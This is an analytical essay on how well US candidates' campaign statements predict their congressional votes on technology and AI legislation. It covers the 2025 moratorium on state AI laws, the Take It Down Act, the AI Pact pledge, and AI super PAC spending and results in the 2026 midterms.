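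By mid-November supporters were looking for other routes. Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that senators had put a bill making it easier for victims of child sexual exploitation to sue platforms into a proposed amendment to the annual defense bill. If it passes that way, members' votes on the defense bill will be almost no evidence of their views on the online safety provision. A separate bill that would let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves had passed the Senate in January, but the House had not taken it up.

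Such delays can have causes unrelated to technology, which candidates' answers to a questionnaire about deepfakes would not help a forecaster predict. Wake Up To Politics' *The Petty Feud Freezing Up Congress* reports that in March, 25 House Republicans threatened to oppose every Senate bill until the Senate passed the SAVE America Act, an unrelated House bill, and then repeatedly shut down the House floor.

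### TikTok

The law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business or face a ban had the opposite history. Members introduced it on March 5, 2024, and the House passed it eight days later by 352 to 65. Republicans voted for it 197 to 15 and Democrats 155 to 50, so predicting from party would have been wrong for 16 percent of the votes. Because Democrats were more divided, their individual statements could have improved the predictions more, but the bill moved so quickly that no candidate in 2022 had seen the text.

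The better-known House vote, 360 to 58 on April 20, was on a larger package that gave ByteDance more time to sell TikTok and also dealt with sanctions and seized Russian assets. The House combined this package with the aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan that it had passed in separate votes the same day, and the Senate passed the combined bill 79 to 18. Senators had no separate roll call on TikTok, so a senator might have voted for or against the bill because of the Ukraine aid, despite having taken the opposite position on the app.

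A campaign promise to be tough on China would have correctly predicted how most Republicans voted on the TikTok bill. Most House Republicans voted for it even though Donald Trump, who was running for president again, opposed it in March 2024. Trump had tried to ban TikTok as president in 2020, and after returning to office in 2025 he repeatedly put off enforcing the law.

### Which promises reached a vote

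The second column of the table paraphrases the kind of position that candidates usually take on each issue.

| Issue | Common campaign statement | Roll call on the floor? | Did the text match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone records | Stop mass collection of Americans' data | House, 2014 | Partly; leaders weakened the bill before the vote |
| Broadband privacy | Protect people's privacy online | Both chambers, 2017 | Poorly; the vote was on canceling one agency's rules |
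| General privacy law | Pass a national privacy law | None on the bills of 2022 or 2024 | No vote to compare |
| Online piracy | Protect American creators from theft | None; leaders shelved both bills in 2012 | No vote to compare |
| Children's safety | Make platforms protect children | Senate, 2024; House, 2026 | Partly; the chambers voted on different standards |
| TikTok | Be tough on Chinese technology | House twice and Senate once, 2024 | Closely in the House in March; later votes were on packages |

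Wide agreement on an issue did not reliably predict whether a vote would take place. In 2022, 53 of 55 committee members supported general privacy legislation, but it never reached the floor. The House did vote to repeal the broadband rules, by a margin of only ten votes. The Republican majority could agree on a repeal without settling what should replace the rules, but a privacy law needed agreement on state laws and lawsuits, and any of several leaders could stop it. Privacy bills are also easy to change before they reach the floor, so a candidate's precise promise about one is less likely to match the later vote.

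How well an answer predicts a vote also depends on how closely the question matches the bill, as the Dutch comparison of party answers with votes showed. Two winners who answered yes to Vote Smart's 2024 question about regulating social media companies could have voted opposite ways on the KIDS Act and both kept their word. One could have supported the bill because it placed new duties on platforms, while the other could have opposed it because those duties were a substitute for tougher ones.

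## Votes on AI in Congress so far, set against earlier statements

Bills on privacy and children's safety were hard to match with campaign statements because leaders rewrote them or never scheduled a vote, and the same has happened to most AI bills. Nearly all votes on the few AI bills that reached the floor were either close to unanimous or strictly along party lines, so campaign statements can explain very little about how members voted.

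The table lists the main floor votes on AI since the start of 2025.

| Date | Chamber and measure | Result | Wrong guesses from party alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 28, 2025 | House: Take It Down Act, on sexual images posted without consent, including AI fakes | 409–2 | 2 |
| May 22, 2025 | House: budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | 215–214 | 2 |
| July 1, 2025 | Senate: amendment removing the moratorium | 99–1 | 1 |
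| July 3, 2025 | House: the budget bill without the moratorium | 218–214 | 2 |
| January 2026 | House: Remote Access Security Act, on foreign use of restricted AI chips over the internet | 369–22 | 22 |
| Early 2026 | House: AI for Main Street Act, on AI advice for small businesses | 395–14 | 14 |
| September 16, 2026 | House: Ratepayer Protection Act, on the electricity costs of data centers | 417–3 | 3 |

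On the five roll calls that were not on the budget bill, guessing each member's vote from party would have been wrong for 42 of 1,731 votes, or 2.4 percent. Campaign statements could have corrected at most those 42.

### A ten-year moratorium inside a tax bill

The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. House Republicans put it in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which carried President Trump's tax cuts and much of his spending program, and the House never voted on the moratorium separately. Republicans who disliked it could vote against it only by voting against the tax cuts, and Democrats who liked it would have had to vote for the whole bill. The 215 to 214 vote in May is therefore good evidence of what members thought of Trump's budget but almost no evidence of their views on AI.

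Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. Senate rules allow challenges to any provision in such a bill whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, and a plain ban on state AI laws was vulnerable to such a challenge. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. A Senate version required states not to regulate AI if they wanted broadband funding, according to techyes.pages.dev's *Senate drops ai moratorium budget bill*. By the time of the vote, the condition applied only to states that wanted a share of a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure (Insurance Journal, 2025).

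Some Republicans objected because they thought their own states had valuable AI rules, and others because the condition put popular internet grants at risk (Axios, 2025). Several Republican senators wrote to Majority Leader John Thune about the moratorium the week before the vote. A majority of Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, also wrote to Congress opposing it, as did parents whose children had died as a result of online harms (PBS).

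Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so four Republican votes were enough to remove the moratorium if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus also voted to remove it. Cruz therefore needed to win over the Republican critics. Over the last weekend of June he negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI copies of their voices. Andrews, writing for a privacy professionals' association, reports that their version would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's images and likenesses.

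Blackburn withdrew from the deal on June 30. She and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, offered an amendment to strike the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment shortly after 4 a.m. the next day, then passed the bill 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie (Inside Privacy).

Cruz said the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out, according to WPLN, a Nashville public radio station. He had an interest in saying so, and nobody can check the claim. But the vote could plausibly have been close, because there may have been only a few firm Republican opponents.

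The vote was 99 to 1 most likely because the moratorium was certain to fail before the voting began, and Republicans saw no point in going on record for a proposal that their own governors opposed. The other votes that night fit this explanation. The Senate had taken at least 45 votes by then, and Blackburn's amendment was the only one to pass (Daily Caller News Foundation). Republicans had been defeating other changes to the bill all night, so the party could hold its members together when it wanted to.

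### What members said before and after

Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill in May. In early June she wrote on X that she had not known about its AI moratorium and would have voted no if she had. She said she would not vote for the bill again unless the Senate removed the moratorium. The Senate removed it, and she voted for the bill in July.

Greene kept her word on the moratorium, but a researcher who counted her May vote as support for it would have recorded a reversal. Studies that infer positions from votes usually assume that members know what they are voting on, but a member who votes for a large bill without reading one of its clauses hasn't taken a position on that clause. Greene may instead have known about the moratorium and changed her mind when conservatives objected, although her later conduct was consistent with her explanation. She resigned from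 Congress in January 2026, so later votes can't show which explanation is right.

Cruz voted to strike his own proposal for federal limits on state AI laws, The Washington Times (2025) reported. He continued to back such limits afterward, so a forecaster would have predicted his position better from his statements than from his vote.

Blackburn voted against the moratorium, consistent with her concerns about musicians and children, but days earlier she had been willing to accept a shorter one. In a statement to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, she said Congress could not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and a privacy framework. A candidate questionnaire item on whether she supported preemption would have missed her condition that federal protections come first.

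Cantwell said that the Senate could not "just run over good state consumer protection laws," but also that the vote would let the parties work together on a federal AI framework (Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). Both sponsors of the amendment could later support a federal law that overrides some state rules without contradicting their earlier statements.

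Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium. Two days earlier he had announced that he would not run again, which he said gave him the "pure freedom to call balls and strikes." He may have voted as others would have if they hadn't had to face voters. But Matsusaka found only a tiny difference between legislators who could run again and those who couldn't, and one senator's vote is not enough to establish a general rule.

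### What a near-unanimous vote can teach

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a senator who claims to oppose preemption means it. A sincere opponent would certainly have voted to strike the moratorium. An insincere one would have done so with a probability of perhaps 98 percent, since almost everyone did. After the vote, the chance that the senator is sincere is

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.98) = 0.704.

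The vote raises the estimate only from 70 percent to 70.4 percent. If the Senate had instead voted on removing the Cruz–Blackburn compromise, with Republican leaders defending it, and insincere opponents had been only 40 percent likely to vote for removal, the same calculation would give 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4), or about 85 percent. A contested vote is informative because it gives people who don't mean what they said a reason to vote against their stated position.

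In hindsight, assuming that every senator would vote with the majority of their party was wrong only once in the 99 to 1 vote. But in mid-June, a forecaster would probably have expected Republicans to defend a provision in their own president's bill. A forecast that all 53 would vote to keep the moratorium would have been wrong for 52 of them.

Earlier statements were a better guide to the outcome. The letters to Thune and Congress were public warnings that the moratorium was in trouble, and it would fail if just a few Republican senators meant them. But no one could have predicted the margin from these statements, because most of the Republicans who voted to strike the moratorium had probably not promised to do so, and some would have voted for a compromise two days before the vote.

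The lopsided vote is some evidence that positions on new technology are unsettled, but weaker evidence than the tally suggests. The text changed several times within about six weeks, from a flat ban to a condition on broadband money, then a condition on a smaller fund, and finally a five-year pause with exceptions, which its two negotiators abandoned. Senators who were open to one version and voted against another hadn't necessarily changed their minds.

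### Votes that cost members little

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of notice. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent, which leaves no record of individual positions. In the House, Republicans voted for it 207 to 2 and Democrats 202 to 0, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for LEGISLATIVE DAY OF APRIL 28, 2025* (2025).

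The two dissenters were Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Eric Burlison of Missouri. Massie called the bill "ripe for abuse" (Caldwell, 2025, *House OKs Anti-'Revenge Porn' Bill Backed by Melania Trump*). His party label could not have identified him as a likely no, but his long record of opposing government power over communications might have. The bill had caused partisan tension in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which nevertheless approved it 49 to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, 2025). Most members who had doubts about the bill voted for it anyway, so the tally would not distinguish them from its strong supporters.

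The AI for Main Street Act was even less controversial. The Small Business Committee approved it 27 to 0 before the House passed it (wtfvote.us' *AI for Main Street Act*). Candidates are unlikely to campaign against advice for small businesses.

The Ratepayer Protection Act looks like a better test because it deals with one of the biggest AI issues of the midterm campaign. Santaliz (2026), in *House votes to curb AI data center costs*, reports that Republican leaders had been non-committal about bringing the bill to the floor, and that the House passed it seven weeks before the election. Two weeks before the vote, Trump had written that communities rejecting data centers would be "backwards and poor," but all but three of the members who voted supported the bill.

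The Ratepayer Protection Act only requires state utility regulators to consider rules that would make data centers pay for some of the new power they need, and states could reject those rules. Speaker of the House Mike Johnson's *House Republicans Pass the Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) nonetheless presents the bill as making companies, not families, responsible for the costs. A member who wanted a national moratorium on data centers and a member who wanted to build as many as possible could therefore both vote yes and tell voters they had acted on electricity bills. The vote is probably more useful as a campaign statement for 2026 than as a test of statements made in 2024.

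The closest Congress has come to a contested floor vote on children and AI was the June 2026 vote on the KIDS Act. Critics objected to the package for opposite reasons, so a member's vote on it is very weak evidence of whether he or she would support rules for chatbots specifically.

The Remote Access Security Act had the most dissenters of the five lopsided measures in the table. It would extend export controls to foreign customers who rent restricted chips over the internet. Here, too, promises to be tough on China would have correctly predicted nearly every vote, but so would assuming that everyone would vote yes.

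A separate proposal, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress more power over exports of advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026. Ten months later, lawmakers were still pressing for it and at least three other chip bills, and Johnson said consensus was growing after a spy scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). In early December, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that leaders had agreed to attach three export bills to the annual defense bill. If so, members will vote on chips, military pay and weapons programs together, and their votes will be as hard to interpret as those on the 2025 budget bill.

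### Proposals that never reached a roll call

Supporters of preemption tried again in late 2025. Trump urged Congress to put a single federal standard in the defense bill or pass it separately, but Republicans dropped the idea from the defense bill after resistance from both parties, so no member had to vote on it (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*). The most important AI dispute of the year produced one recorded vote on preemption alone, which was 99 to 1.

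The committees were busier in 2026. In June the House Science Committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to write the government's AI standards center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September, though its list evidently leaves out the data center bill. One bill in that account would require developers of advanced AI to be transparent, report incidents and submit to outside audits, which makes it a frontier AI bill. But committee votes are a poor guide to how the full House would vote, because members with a special interest in a subject are more likely to seek a seat on the committee.

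Pressure for a vote on model safety grew in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about self-improving AI and several companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. Cruz, Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating a safety bill that they might introduce within a week (LaCasse (2026), *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Less than three weeks later the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the election (Everett and Gold (2026), *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal were meanwhile asking leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender (2026), *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The House had already recessed until after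 the midterms (McDaniel (2026), *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*).

Other senators tried to pass bills without a roll call. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September 2026. John Kennedy, the Louisiana Republican who had crossed party lines on net neutrality in 2018, wanted quick action on a bill requiring developers to build in an emergency shutdown (Mark, 2026, *Senate BLOCKS AI 'kill switch' bill*). A Republican objected to a safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, but two of Warner's other bills passed, one on health care cybersecurity and one on customer service at the tax agency (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

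One senator's objection is enough to block a request to pass a bill by unanimous consent, so a headline saying that the Senate blocked a bill can wrongly suggest that a majority opposed it. The senator who made the request and the one who objected have taken public positions, but the other 98 may not have. A forecaster therefore can't tell whether the bill would have won 30 votes or 70.

### Scorecards and the tests that remain

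Interest groups publish scorecards that grade members on selected votes, but a scorecard is reliable only if the group describes those votes correctly. The AFL-CIO, the largest American labor federation, lists how each House member voted on what it describes as an amendment to ban state and local AI laws, and gives the result as 218 to 214. The July 3, 2025 vote on the budget bill had the same tally, but the Senate had already removed the ban from that bill. If that is the vote the AFL-CIO scored, it marked 218 Republicans as supporting a ban that was no longer in the text, including Greene, who had made its removal a condition of her vote.

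The official record can mislead too. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* gives the purpose of Blackburn's amendment as striking "the section relating to support for artificial intelligence." Someone coding votes from such descriptions could easily take the 99 yes votes as opposition to AI funding. The amendment removed a ban on state regulation, so a yes vote was a vote to let states regulate. The double negative is easy to misread, and MeriTalk described Tillis as the single yes vote when he was the single no.

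No published study appears to have matched candidates' statements on AI with their later votes, and there is too little to match. Most members who voted on AI in 2025 and 2026 won their seats in 2024, when Vote Smart's questionnaire had no question on AI and the moratorium didn't exist. Greene, Blackburn and Cruz made their relevant statements while in office. Comparing those statements with their votes is useful, but it can't show whether newcomers do what they promised as candidates.

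A good test would need a recorded vote on AI alone, on a text close to a question that candidates had answered, with enough members on each side to compare their answers. None of the seven votes in the table meets all three conditions. The Senate vote on the moratorium comes closest in subject, but only one senator dissented. The two House votes on the budget bill were very close, but hardly any members based their vote on AI.

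## What candidates said about AI in the 2026 campaign

In 2026, several groups asked candidates where they stood on AI, some candidates built their campaigns around it, and rival donor networks spent tens of millions of dollars on their preferred candidates. Forecasters therefore have far more evidence than they did after the 2024 election, but it is scattered, and only a little of it resembles the text of a bill.

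### Questionnaires, guides and scores

Public First Action, a nonprofit that wants stronger AI safeguards, drew up the most relevant questionnaire. The group planned to send it to candidates for the House, the Senate, governor and attorney general, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate*. The questions covered transparency, protecting children, effects on workers, national security risks, whistleblower protections, and how federal and state governments should share responsibility for AI. The last topic is probably the most useful to a forecaster because it bears on preemption, the dispute behind the 99 to 1 Senate vote.

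Axios doesn't name anyone who answered or say whether the group would publish the answers. Private answers can still affect which candidates get support, because the group has ties to three super PACs. But the PACs also consider who can win, so outsiders may be unable to tell a candidate who gave ideal answers in a hopeless district from one who never replied.

The Center for Humane Technology's *Voter Guide* gives voters five questions to ask candidates and advice on judging the answers. A companion guide for campaigns suggests ways to talk about AI "in a way that connects with people," so a candidate who has read it may answer voters' questions well without having thought much about legislation. The center says that most candidates haven't had the bandwidth to understand how AI works, which is close to the skeptics' argument about unsettled positions. Both guides also highlight issues on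 which Americans agree, and answers on those issues are the least useful for distinguishing one member from another.

Nobody seems to have counted how many 2026 candidates mentioned AI on their websites. A partial precedent is the Center for AI Policy's *Campaign AI Scorecard* (2024), which covered the presidential tickets and the Senate candidates in battleground states and open seats. It marked a website red if it didn't mention AI, yellow if it mentioned AI without a specific proposal, and green if it had at least one specific proposal. This is a sensible measure of precision, but a candidate with one proposal about cellphones and chatbots in schools would get the same green mark as one who wanted licenses for advanced models.

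Newsweek rated sitting members' records on AI from one (skeptic) to five (booster). *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that the scores mostly did not follow party lines, except on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. If the scores are sound, party is already a fair guide to votes on data centers, and a member's own statements should add more to predictions of votes on other AI issues. The scores can't cover newcomers, who have no record in Congress to rate.

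### The AI Pact

By September 2026, more than 15 candidates had signed the AI Pact, a pledge of five promises about AI and data centers. The pact grew out of the Political Integrity Project, a group that campaigns against money in politics, and a progressive political action committee funds it. Signers promise to advocate mandatory safety reviews for AI models, support an "AI dividend" for workers, and make sure consumers and companies can sue over harms that models cause. On data centers, they promise to support policies that would ban tax breaks, backroom deals and excessive energy use.

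These promises are more specific than the 2010 net neutrality pledge, whose signers mainly promised to "fight" for a principle. A member who signed the Pact and then voted to remove mandatory safety reviews from a bill would plainly have broken a promise. The commitment on data centers is looser, since a signer could defend voting either way on a bill that ended tax breaks without limiting energy use. The Pact also omits a data center moratorium, because several unions support building data centers and the founders wanted a minimum that candidates with strong union ties could accept. A signature therefore doesn't indicate how a member would vote on one, the data center question on which Democrats differ most.

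The signers' election results limit its use further. Dan Osborn, an independent running for the Senate in Nebraska and the only signer who wasn't a Democrat, lost to the Republican incumbent, Pete Ricketts. Gina Hinojosa won the Texas governor's race, so she will not vote in Congress. Will Lawrence seems to be the clearest case of a signer who will. He won a competitive Democratic primary in the Michigan district of Tom Barrett, a Republican who lost his seat.

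Every signer who enters Congress will be a Democrat, so the Pact can predict votes better than party label only on issues that divide Democrats. Mandatory safety reviews might divide them if party leaders accepted a weaker bill to win Republican votes. If Democrats vote together for reviews, the signatures will add nothing to a prediction based on party, as was the case with Ann McLane Kuster's net neutrality pledge.

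### Statements that a vote could contradict

A pledge to "protect children from AI" is compatible with almost any bill, as the fight over the KIDS Act showed. A pledge to "require independent testing before release" is more specific, so a member who made it and then voted against an amendment containing that requirement would appear to contradict it.

Several members of the next Congress have taken different positions on AI. Ricketts wants to restrict foreign adversaries' access to AI chips, according to Axios. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who won reelection, introduced a bill to give companies a tax credit for 30 percent of their spending on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year (Axios, *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026*, 2026). Annie Andrews, who won a Senate seat in South Carolina, nicknamed her Republican opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline."

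Trahan (2026), a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters backed guardrails in the midterms and that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote his party's counterpart in the same series, on how Republicans can help America "win the AI race safely." The series is about the 2028 election, so the essays are statements of current views, not campaign promises.

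| Position | Member | Vote that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on superintelligence and a cabinet-level AI agency | Abdul El-Sayed, new Democratic senator from Michigan | A no on either |
| Restrict adversaries' access to AI chips | Pete Ricketts, returning Republican senator from Nebraska | A no on tighter export controls |
| A tax credit for AI training | Josh Gottheimer, returning Democratic representative from New Jersey | A no on his own bill |
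| "Data Center Darline" | Annie Andrews, new Democratic senator from South Carolina | Perhaps a yes on federal help for data centers |
| Guardrails for AI | Lori Trahan, Democratic representative from Massachusetts | Hardly any |
| Win the AI race safely | Nathaniel Moran, Republican representative from Texas | Hardly any |

El-Sayed's call for a ban on superintelligence is the most precise position in the table, but no such ban is close to a Senate vote. Support for "guardrails" could apply to a dozen bills and doesn't predict anyone's vote on any of them. Chip controls are specific and likely to come to a vote, but a promise to be tough on China rarely distinguishes one member from another, as with the Remote Access Security Act.

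Even a precise statement may not concern frontier AI. Mallory McMorrow, who ran in the same Michigan Senate race as El-Sayed, proposed to stop chatbots from presenting themselves as licensed professionals. That proposal is easy to check against a bill, but it would not help predict her vote on audits of model developers. Luke Bronin, running for a House seat in Connecticut, wanted tax policies that spread the wealth AI creates. Many Democrats could say the same while disagreeing about who should pay the tax.

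### What the donors wanted and what they got

Leading the Future, a super PAC that launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state AI laws. It raised $125 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's two founders, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). Public First Action wants binding safety rules for companies that build the most advanced models, and Anthropic, one of those companies, gave it $40 million. Each group funds one super PAC that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

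*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) describes another camp of tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. The camp's two groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, spent mostly to defeat candidates, and Guardrails Alliance says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic."

Estimates of total spending differ. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, citing a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Gage reports $72.3 million as of November 6, with $27.9 million from Leading the Future's side and $44.4 million from groups that favor regulation. On Gage's figures, the groups that favor regulation spent more on this kind of campaigning, contrary to the popular view that the industry far outspends its critics. Much of the critics' money came from Anthropic, which is itself an AI company.

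Leading the Future chose three competitive races in November and lost them all. Public First's record split by party.

| Network | Candidates it supported in November | Won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, competitive races | Darline Graham, Aaron Flint, Laurie Buckhout (all Republicans) | 0 of 3 |
| Public First, Democrats | Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks, Scott Wiener | 4 of 4 |
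| Public First, Republicans | Pete Ricketts, Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer, Alex Mealer | 1 of 5 |

A guess based only on party, that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose, would have been right about 11 of the 12. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance targeted ten candidates, nine of them Republicans, and all ten lost. Adding the two groups' totals gives 11 defeats because both targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Gage rightly warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, also doubt that AI had a large effect. In the poll they cite, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, but more named corruption, the cost of living or the Iran war. New members are therefore unlikely to believe that they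 owe their seats to an AI position, so they have less reason to keep it.

Leading the Future won in safe seats. It also supported Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat who beat Singer, the rival network's candidate. Stan reports that about $10 million went into the general election, mostly in safe seats, so most of the group's November victories were in races its candidates were very likely to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that candidates backed by cryptocurrency and AI money won every safe race but lost most of the competitive ones.

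Sataua (2026) notes in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that more of the money was spent before November, and it got better results in the primaries. In *Election results*, White assessed crypto and AI super PAC spending in the primaries for 88 seats. The spenders got the result they wanted in 80, missed in four and had mixed results in four. Yet 28 percent of the $133.8 million went to the losing side, so the defeats must have come in unusually expensive races. Spending small sums on many favorites produces a high win rate without showing that the money changed anything.

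### Whether the words belong to the candidate

Good Morning America found three similar lines about China on the websites of candidates whom Leading the Future had supported in the March primaries. The candidates may simply agree, since the idea is common among Republicans. The wording may also have come from a consultant who wrote for several campaigns, or it may echo Leading the Future, which argues that regulation helps China.

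To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know when each of the three websites adopted the text and whether Republicans without the group's support used the same wording. The donor's influence would be the likelier explanation if the lines appeared only after the money did, while a template or a shared view would be likelier if dozens of candidates the group hadn't funded had the same lines.

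Who wrote such lines matters less for forecasting than it seems, though, because they fit almost any AI bill. Ricketts, whom the rival network supported, also campaigned on China, and he concluded that the government should restrict chip sales.

The identity of the spender is probably better evidence than the text, because Leading the Future has a clear position on preemption and a strong interest in choosing people who share it. Its choices are still an imperfect sign. Suppose 60 percent of a party's winners favor overriding state AI laws. If the group supported only people who agreed with it, its support would settle the matter. If it picked half of its candidates for their safe seats, without regard to their views, the chance that any one of them favors preemption would be

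0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8.

This is better than 60 percent, but one in five of the group's chosen winners would then vote the other way.

The industry also supported candidates whose stated positions it can't have liked. Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for Senate in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium on data centers, Axios reported. Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group that favors Republicans, spent about $1 million supporting him, according to Gage. Either the group didn't believe he meant it, or it cared more about keeping a Democrat out of the seat. Rouhandeh similarly thinks the industry spent $4.5 million on Graham because it was desperate for allies, not to reward an outstanding champion.

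Advertising offers even less evidence of candidates' positions, because the networks' ads mostly didn't mention AI. Koltai, who analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns, found that Leading the Future paid for ads praising Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, for having "fought back against MAGA" and calling Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior." Public First's super PACs did the same, with ads for a Trump-friendly Republican and a Trump critic, both in Texas. Super PACs can't legally coordinate such ads with candidates, so the ads don't commit the candidates to any position.

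### Donations and votes

The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues that super PAC spending can decide whether a new member of Congress supports a bill that the corporations behind the spending oppose. It also argues that AI donors are copying a method the cryptocurrency industry had already used. The center opposes large donations in general, and its case rests on the history of other industries because there are hardly any contested AI votes to examine. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) describes executives and companies as betting that their spending will let them influence the AI bills Congress is developing.

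The statistical evidence is less conclusive. Lalisse and Bonica found that donor records help to predict votes, but neither study shows that the money caused the votes. Donors give to people who already agree with them, and in the data this looks the same as buying influence.

How long a forecast stays accurate depends partly on whether donors select candidates or persuade them. If donors mostly select people who already agree with them, a winner's position should survive if the money stops. If donors persuade, the member's vote will follow whatever the donors currently want, and an old campaign statement will be a poor guide. Money can also influence members who received none of it, by making them afraid of becoming the next target. Votes cast out of fear would show no link to the member's own donors.

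The AI industry's electoral threat probably weakened over the year. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the industry's super PACs changed tactics after a backlash in both parties. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million and has promised to return in 2028. Anyone using these groups' spending as a clue should check both sides, because the tracker announced in *New Website Tracks AI Dark Money Campaign Spending* (Demand Progress, 2026) follows only Leading the Future. A member who benefited more from Public First's spending would look independent there.

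### The race in New York's 12th district

The June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district came closest to a vote on AI policy. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, had cowritten the RAISE Act, a New York law on the safety of frontier models. His campaign plan covered frontier model safety, data privacy, deepfakes, data centers and jobs. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, Stan reports, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Together, that is more than a quarter of what AI super PACs spent on congressional races this cycle.

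Bores, an author of an AI law, came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores's defeat was therefore not much of a setback for AI regulation. The district is so Democratic that Lasher will probably win the seat, and he may vote the same way as Bores, whom Leading the Future had singled out as an opponent.

The race also shows that donors' preferences can be a misleading guide to a winner's position. Lasher's own statements suggested that he supported strict rules, but a forecaster who knew only that Leading the Future got the result it wanted would have guessed that he opposed them. Lasher's record on AI as a candidate is thinner than Bores's, though, because Bores had already steered a bill on frontier models into law and could hardly have backed away from it unnoticed.

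### What the winners have on record

Scott Wiener has the strongest record on AI of any newcomer. As a California state senator, he wrote Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the safety of advanced AI. He also joined state senators Andrew Gounardes of New York and Mary Edly-Allen of Illinois in urging AI companies to agree on safety commitments that outsiders would verify. The lawmakers stressed that such an agreement would not replace state, federal or international action, according to a California Senate press release. Wiener's law came before Public First spent money supporting him. Having written the law, he also has a personal reason to oppose a federal bill that would override it, and he might do so even if he liked the bill's safety rules.

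El-Sayed is also unusually clear for a newcomer. Besides wanting a new agency, he held a rally in front of a data center site that OpenAI and Oracle are developing in Michigan, and he opposed approving such projects until the federal government had guardrails (Keith 2026, *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines*). That condition resembles Bernie Sanders's proposed moratorium, so El-Sayed's vote on it should be easy to guess. Andrews campaigned on the same anger in South Carolina, but she expressed it through a nickname for an opponent, which leaves her free to choose almost any remedy.

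Rutinel, Poindexter and Brooks won House seats with help from Public First's Democratic arm. A forecaster can infer that they gave the network some reason to think they favored AI safeguards, but that is a much weaker basis for predicting their votes than Wiener's law or El-Sayed's agency.

Returning members also have a record of votes and bills. Ritchie Torres of New York scores 3.4 on Newsweek's scale, which leans toward the boosters, and he is the only Democrat for whom pro-AI groups spent more than $1 million. Gottheimer helps lead a House Democratic commission on AI policy, but nearly everyone agrees on the subject of his training bill, as the 395 to 14 vote on AI advice for small businesses suggests. Neither man's record shows how he would vote on mandatory testing. Still, the two are among the more useful cases for testing whether stated positions predict votes, because they are closer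 to the industry than most Democrats, and predictions based on party alone tend to be wrong for such members.

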